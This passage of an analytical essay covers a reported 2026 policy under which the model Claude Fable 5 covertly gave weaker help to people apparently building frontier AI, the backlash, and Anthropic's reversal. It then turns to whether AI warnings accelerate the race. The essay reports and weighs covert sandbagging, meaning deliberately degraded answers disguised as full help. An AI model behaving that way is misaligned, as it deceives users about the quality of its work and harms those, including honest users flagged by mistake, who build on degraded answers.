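The clearest case of a company using a guardrail against other developers came with the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that readers found the policy in a paragraph deep in the model's 319-page system card. Under that policy, Fable would deliberately give weaker help, without saying so, to people who seemed to be building frontier language models.

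Willison (2026) preserves the original wording. The limits covered requests about pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic could make Fable less effective on these requests by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or switching on a small set of extra trained parameters, while Fable still appeared to be helping. By contrast, when Fable's classifiers detected dangerous requests about biology or hacking, it openly passed them to a weaker model.

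Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It justified them by citing AI models' growing ability to speed up their own development. It added that technical limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its ban on building competing models.

Within hours, researchers and developers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hinder people who develop AI for medical research. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group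 Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic backed down the next day, ending the secrecy but keeping the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company's apps would now notify users when Fable passed a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connected their own software to Fable would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had chosen a weaker model as a fallback.

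Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, gives a fuller safety rationale for the limits. The company feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks, possibly without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. A heading elsewhere in the document calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase may refer only to the ban on building competing models, though it sounds commercial.

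Hiding the limits made some sense as security, because a developer who knew that a classifier had flagged his request could reword it. If he didn't know, he might waste days on a plausible but poor answer. Honest users flagged by mistake could also waste days, or build a product on a bad answer, because they could not tell whether Fable's answer was an ordinary error or had been made worse on purpose.

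The restriction itself is easier to defend. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, and that its motives may have been partly competitive and partly about safety. One way to separate these motives would be to offer full access to competitors whose safeguards matched Anthropic's. The company already planned to let vetted biologists use abilities it withheld from the public. A similar scheme for AI developers would serve the safety purpose while giving up much of the commercial advantage.

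The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic tried to avoid helping some outsiders build frontier models, but not that it succeeded. The hidden version lasted about a day, and the government suspended Fable altogether on 12 June. Other developers could still use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and Z.ai and Moonshot released their strongest models that summer.

### Whether warnings speed up the race

Warnings may also speed up research by convincing people that powerful AI is possible and worth building. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

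This is one man's recollection, and he may have enjoyed the irony. But he was there, and his account concerns the founding of two companies that later led the field. It also fits what happened with GPT-2, when OpenAI's refusal to release the full model probably encouraged people to replicate it.

Governments can react in the same way. Amodei describes the next few years as the period when AI will matter most geopolitically. A president who accepts that description but rejects his proposed remedy has a strong reason to go faster, and Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" is consistent with this. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that a company whose technology supposedly decides the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which he thinks raises both its valuation and the barriers facing its competitors. If he is right,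 warnings could attract money and political support to the whole field while making it harder for new companies to enter.

Warnings may have contributed little to the race after 2023. Trump already wanted to beat China before Amodei wrote his essay, and China was already promoting open models. Yudkowsky's earlier warnings could have a large effect because few people took human-level AI seriously at the time. By 2026, a would-be competitor could learn far more about how much there was to gain from AI from Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion than from its chief executive's warnings.
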